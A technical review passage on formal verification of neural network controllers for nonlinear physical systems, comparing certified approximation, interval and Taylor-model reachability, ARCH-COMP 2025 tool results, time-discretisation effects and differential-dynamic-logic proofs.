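In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues replace dReal with a method that needs only linear reasoning. They divide the region into boxes. In each box, they take the tangent at the centre and bound its Lagrange remainder, which gives linear upper and lower bounds on f. The neural network verifier Marabou then searches the box for a state where the network is ε or more away from the further of the two bounds. If none exists, the network is within ε of f throughout the box.

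If Marabou finds a state, the program computes the true error there. An error above ε refutes the bound in that box. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the program splits the box in half along the variable that contributes most to the tangent's error, then repeats the test on both halves. It also splits a box without running Marabou when the range of the remainder is wider than ε.

The next table gives the times for four networks with three hidden layers of 64 units each. The third column shows the bound ε that both methods had to prove.

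| System | Variables | ε | First-order models (seconds) | dReal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 3.1 | 459 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 47 | Over 3,600 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 160 | Over 3,600 |
| Two coupled sines | 2 | 0.02 | 193 | Over 3,600 |

Mathiesen and colleagues tested nine networks of this size. Their method certified all nine, while dReal ran out of time on seven. The difference was much smaller for the six small networks from the earlier study, and dReal was faster on three of them. The system of coupled sines is similar to a pendulum, and its region covers a full turn of both angles. Over a step of 0.05 seconds, an error of 0.02 in a rate of change adds only 0.001 to the state.

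If the bound fails in some boxes, the program can still report which others it has certified. In one experiment, a network predicted 50 steps of a system with two variables. Its mean squared error on test data was 0.002, a typical error of about 0.045, but the program found 1,955 states where the error exceeded the tolerance of 0.1. It certified 97.2% of the region. A safety proof could still use this network, but it would have to show that the loop never enters the remaining 2.8%, or use a larger ε there. Mathiesen and colleagues note that ε may differ from box to box, which would also help near an equilibrium, where a proof of convergence needs the error to vanish.

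Their largest experiment compared two networks. The first, with five layers of 1,024 units, was trained to model the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. The second, with five layers of 128 units, approximated the first. Proving that the two differ by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. The proof bounds only the difference between the networks, so using the small network to verify the Lorenz system itself would also require a bound on the large network's error.

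As with hybridisation, the number of boxes rises steeply with the number of variables. Mathiesen and colleagues reduce this growth by treating each component of f separately and splitting boxes only along the variables in which that component is nonlinear. For the pendulum, the new velocity is nonlinear only in the angle, so each box can cover the full range of velocities and torques. A quadrotor's equations multiply sines and cosines of several angles, so the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of variables involved.

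## What do comparisons between environment models show?

A verifier can also work directly from the nonlinear equations. A proof then holds for the equations as written, so nobody has to build a linear model and bound its error. However, these tools are not complete, unlike a MILP solver on a linear model. They overestimate the set of states the system can reach and may end without a verdict. In the main competition for such tools, the difficulty of verifying a system often came from something other than nonlinear equations. In several cases, the training of the network or the treatment of time mattered more.

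### Working with the nonlinear equations

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which Bacci and colleagues used for the cart-pole. It does not record how quantities depend on each other, so for x between 0 and 1 it gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0. Over many steps, the missing dependencies produce the wrapping effect.

A Taylor model avoids much of this by writing each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval for the remaining error. Suppose the rod starts at rest at θ = 0.1s, where s is any number between −1 and 1, and the policy is a = −10θ − 2v. After one step

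v' = −0.075s − 0.000125s³

with an error below 0.0000001. The formula records that a rod starting on the right moves left, which a box would forget. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also describe a set by polynomials in a few parameters but turn new errors into additional parameters. Tools of this kind still use many linear approximations, especially for the network, but they compute them afresh at each step and include the error.

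Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues made an early attempt using only intervals in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015). They analysed a cart-pole with iSAT3, a solver that splits and narrows intervals until it has ruled out every unsafe run or can narrow them no further, in which case the result may be inconclusive. One 20-millisecond step required over 400 constraints. For a simple property, the solver completed three steps in 660 seconds and timed out at four.

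Scheibler and colleagues then gave the solver built-in routines for the network and the cart-pole. With these, it took 75 seconds to cover 500 steps of the simple property, although it needed 1,024-bit numbers because of rounding errors. For a harder property, which required reasoning backwards from the network's outputs to its inputs, the longest run they report is ten steps, or 0.2 seconds of the cart-pole's motion.

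The study kept the sines and cosines but replaced the continuous-time differential equations with Runge–Kutta steps of 2 milliseconds, which average several estimates of the slope. It gave no bound on the error this introduces. The weights in the printed averaging formula add up to 7/6 instead of 1, so a cart moving at 1 m/s would travel 23.3 millimetres in 20 milliseconds instead of 20. This is probably a misprint, but if the program contained the same mistake, its proofs would be about the wrong system, however carefully the solver treated the nonlinear terms.

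*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) gives a much faster way to use intervals in continuous time. For the pendulum, the method tracks the four edges of a box, which are the smallest and largest angle and the smallest and largest velocity. A run can leave the box only through an edge, so the upper velocity edge only has to move as fast as the largest possible acceleration among states on that edge. The four edges obey four differential equations, and simulating these once gives a box for every moment.

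The torque on each edge comes from CROWN's bounds on the network. Jafarpour and colleagues compared three ways of computing these bounds, using a vehicle with four state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Bounding the network's output over the whole box gave by far the largest sets. Running CROWN separately for each edge gave much smaller sets but took longer. Running CROWN once for the whole box and evaluating its affine formulas on each edge was the best compromise, about as fast as the first method and nearly as tight as the second.

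Jafarpour and colleagues also tested their method on the linear quadrotor of Everett and colleagues. With the same network and time step of 0.1 seconds, the boxes were very similar to those of Reach-LP. This is expected, since they also argue that the two methods give identical sets on a linear system if both use Euler integration with a small enough step. A method for nonlinear systems therefore need not be looser on linear ones. The tests don't measure how much the nonlinear terms loosen the bounds, since the vehicle and the quadrotor are different systems with different networks. The guarantee also assumes an exact solution of the edge equations, while the experiments solved them numerically.

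### The ARCH-COMP results

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the seventh round for systems with neural network controllers, in which five tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. In most benchmarks, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and its output stays constant until the next reading, while the physical system moves continuously (sample-and-hold).

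Of the twelve benchmarks, only VerticalCAS and spacecraft docking have linear equations of motion. The docking equations are a first-order approximation of orbital motion, so that benchmark already uses a linearised environment. The other ten are nonlinear, some only slightly. The cruise-control equations contain a small quadratic term for air drag, and the only nonlinear term in the equations for the cart with a rotating weight is 0.1 times a sine.

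The next table shows how many seconds each tool needed for a proof. "Violated" means the tool reported a failure, "open" means it reached no verdict, and a dash means Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list no result. The VerticalCAS results follow separately.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 26.8 | 0.07 |
| Rotating weight, ReLU network | 9.7 | 2.8 | 232 | 25.0 | – |
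| Rotating weight, sigmoid network | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 118 | 0.02 |
| Unicycle | 8.1 | 10.1 | 16.3 | Open | – |
| Single pendulum | 3.8 | 0.6 | 11.1 | 99.5 | Violated |
| Double pendulum, first network | Open | 66.7 | 2,399 | Open | – |
| Double pendulum, second network | Violated | Violated | Violated | Open | – |
| Airplane | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | – |
| Attitude control | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | Open | Unclear |
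| Quadrotor | 30.4 | 3,485 | Open | Open | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 423 | 129 | Open | Open | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.0 | 20.9 | 5.2 | 405 | 42.4 |
| Cart-pole | Open | Open | – | Open | – |
| Docking (linear) | Open | – | Open | Open | – |

The quadrotor has twelve state variables and equations with many products of sines and cosines, yet CORA proved in half a minute that it settles at its target height. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with each starting range reduced to a hundredth of its width. Reach-LP takes about 0.1 seconds on the simplified linear quadrotor, which has six variables. Keeping the full equations probably adds a lot of computing time, but the networks, time spans and computers also differ.

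No tool solved the linear docking benchmark. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear property. But they also report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". The reachable set doesn't depend on the property, so the property can't be the whole explanation.

The benchmark also allows starting speeds very close to the limit. At the nearest starting corner, the speed can already be 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a slight overestimate of the reachable set crosses the limit at once. JuliaReach proved the property in 4 seconds after halving the range of starting velocities, which raises the margin from 0.007 to 0.205 m/s.

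In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to drive around an obstacle. The benchmark has two networks of the same size, and the robot's equations are the same for both, but one network was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the set-trained network over 200 times faster than the other, and JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the set-trained one. If a comparison of two environment models also changed the network, it would be easy to wrongly attribute such a difference to the environment model.

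The cart-pole is hard to verify because its network acts every 0.02 seconds and the property concerns the period from 8 to 10 seconds. The tool has to pass its set of possible states through the network about 500 times, and each pass can add to the overestimate. CORA proved the property in 241 seconds, but only after each starting range was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

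Whether tools find VerticalCAS safe depends on how the model treats the pilot. Most tools could not handle all the permitted accelerations, so the organisers offered two simplifications, one in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and one in which the pilot always chooses the worst. At an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV all found the system safe with the middle acceleration and unsafe with the worst. Akintunde and colleagues had already found a failure at that rate. JuliaReach proved the system safe there but missed this failure because it analysed only the middle acceleration.

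Failing runs are more conclusive in this competition than in a study of a linearised model. CORA and JuliaReach take one starting state and compute a reachable set guaranteed to contain the run from it. If the whole set violates the property, that run also violates it under the original equations, with no need for a replay.

### Time steps as a second approximation

Harapanahalli and Coogan's tool immrax models the network as reacting continuously to the state instead of holding its output between readings. This changed the result for the single pendulum. The rod starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds onwards. The other four tools held the output for 0.05 seconds at a time and proved that the rod always meets this requirement. With continuous feedback, a rod starting from the upper corner of the initial range enters the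 required range only after 0.5 seconds.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues don't explain why faster feedback does worse. A likely reason is that a balancing policy applies less torque as the rod approaches upright. Holding the torque delays this reduction, so the rod gets a slightly stronger push and arrives a little earlier. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different closed loops, and the relevant one in practice is for the loop that matches how the controller runs.

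The report names attitude control, the task of turning a rigid body in space, as a second case, but its accounts of immrax's result conflict. According to the summary table and discussion, immrax found a violation, but according to the section on immrax, it verified the benchmark. The benchmark's description also gives the aim as showing that the property fails, although three tools proved that it holds. The pendulum is therefore the only clear evidence that the different abstraction changed a result.

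Many linear models also replace continuous motion with discrete time steps, which is a second approximation. ARCH-COMP's discrete versions use forward Euler integration, which updates the angle with the old velocity, while Gym's pendulum uses the new velocity. Suppose the rod is at rest upright and the motor applies its full torque of 2 for one step of 0.05 seconds. Under constant acceleration, the rod moves 0.0075 radians. Forward Euler gives 0 and Gym's equations give 0.015. Replacing sin θ with θ at 0.1 radians has a much smaller effect, changing the next angle by less than 0.00001 radians.

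If the policy damps the motion strongly, the choice of scheme makes little difference in the long run. With a = −10θ − 2v, all four loops are stable, and deviations near upright shrink per step by a factor of 0.861 under continuous feedback, 0.858 under exact sample-and-hold, 0.859 under forward Euler and 0.837 under Gym's equations.

With weak damping, the discretisation scheme can determine whether a controller fails persistently in the model, meaning that the system never reaches its goal however long it runs. One example is the policy a = −0.25v, used to bring a hanging rod to rest. Under exact sample-and-hold, small swings shrink to about 2% of their size in ten seconds, and Gym's equations give the same result. In the forward Euler model, the swings never shrink, because the integration error adds exactly as much energy as the policy removes. A verifier using that model would report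 a persistent failure that doesn't occur in the real rod.

Integration error can also hide a real persistent failure. Without any torque or friction, a rod released close to the bottom swings forever and never reaches upright. In the model, forward Euler enlarges small swings by almost 2% per step until the rod goes over the top. A smaller time step makes such errors grow more slowly but doesn't remove them. A proof about behaviour over unlimited time therefore has to bound the integration error as well as the error of the linear model, or work with the continuous equations directly.

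### Safety from a proof about the physical system

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use the continuous equations but compute no reachable sets. They start from a control envelope, a rule that determines which actions are permitted in each state. They prove, without involving the network, that every controller that obeys this rule keeps the physical system safe forever. They write the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that contain differential equations, and the program KeYmaera X checks it. A network verifier then only has to establish that the network obeys the rule in every state of an inductive invariant.

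In their cruise-control example, a car is at distance p behind another that drives at constant speed, and it closes in at speed w. If it can brake at a rate of B, it avoids a collision as long as

w² ≤ 2Bp

because it needs a distance of w²/(2B) to stop closing in. This inequality, together with p > 0, is the invariant. The car may keep its speed only if the inequality will still hold when the controller next decides, at most 0.1 seconds later. In the experiments B is 100. At a distance of 10, a car closing in at 30 may therefore keep its speed, but one closing in at 40 has to brake. (If the units are metres and seconds, a braking rate of 100 is about ten times what a real car can achieve.)

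The verifier checks one decision at a time, so overestimates cannot build up, and the proof also covers the motion between decisions. Bacci and colleagues had already proved cruise-control policies safe for unlimited time, but in a discrete-time model.

The rule contains squares and products, which most network verifiers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues replace these terms with OVERT's piecewise-linear bounds. A counterexample found this way may be spurious, but a ReLU network is a single affine formula in the region around it. The program can therefore substitute that formula for the network and settle the original nonlinear question exactly. The linear bounds serve only to save time, and the verdict doesn't depend on their accuracy. For one cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units, the analysis took 228 seconds without the bounds and 87 with the coarsest bounds. Two finer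 settings took 300 and 139 seconds, so tighter bounds did not reliably help. The network broke the rule on about 3% of its inputs, and simulations from some of these states ended in crashes.

The main test used VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLU units each. The intruder was assumed to fly level. The test covered relative altitudes up to 8,000 feet, climb rates up to 100 feet per second and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. It left out the advisory "clear of conflict".

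| Previous advice | Verdict | Hours | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
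| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one failure, the system tells the pilot to climb, then reverses its advice, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" required the exact check, because with linear bounds alone, spurious counterexamples would have made the result inconclusive. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks that are safe in level flight.

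The method requires a suitable envelope that has been proved. Such proofs exist in the literature for aircraft and cars, but a new machine may need a new one. An envelope can also forbid harmless actions, so a network that breaks the rule is shown to be unsafe only if someone finds a run that ends in a collision. The logic can handle nonlinear differential equations, even ones that nobody can solve by formula, but the motion in these two examples is simple, so they give little evidence of how the method would perform on a quadrotor.

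### Why the results are hard to compare

In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks for verifying policies over many steps. ARCH-COMP comes closest to providing them, but none of the tools entered in 2025 replaced a nonlinear environment with one fixed linear model. VenMas, a MILP-based program by Akintunde and colleagues, took part in an earlier round.

The pendulum is the closest to a direct comparison. OVERT proved its property in 77 seconds, and the competition's tools needed between 0.6 and 99 seconds for almost the same starting range. These times don't show whether the linear bounds helped, because OVERT's property covered separate time steps, while the competition's covered one second of continuous motion. The angle limits and the computers also differed.

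Verdicts are as hard to compare as times. Hosseini and colleagues reported that a cart-pole policy balances the pole forever in their piecewise-linear model, while the nonlinear cart-pole in ARCH-COMP remains open for its full starting set. But the competition requires the cart and pole to come within 0.001 of their target, which is much harder to prove than that the pole stays up, so the difference doesn't show that the linear model was too optimistic. To isolate the linear model's effect, someone would have to verify one network with both the linear model and the nonlinear equations, keeping the starting set, property and treatment of time the same.
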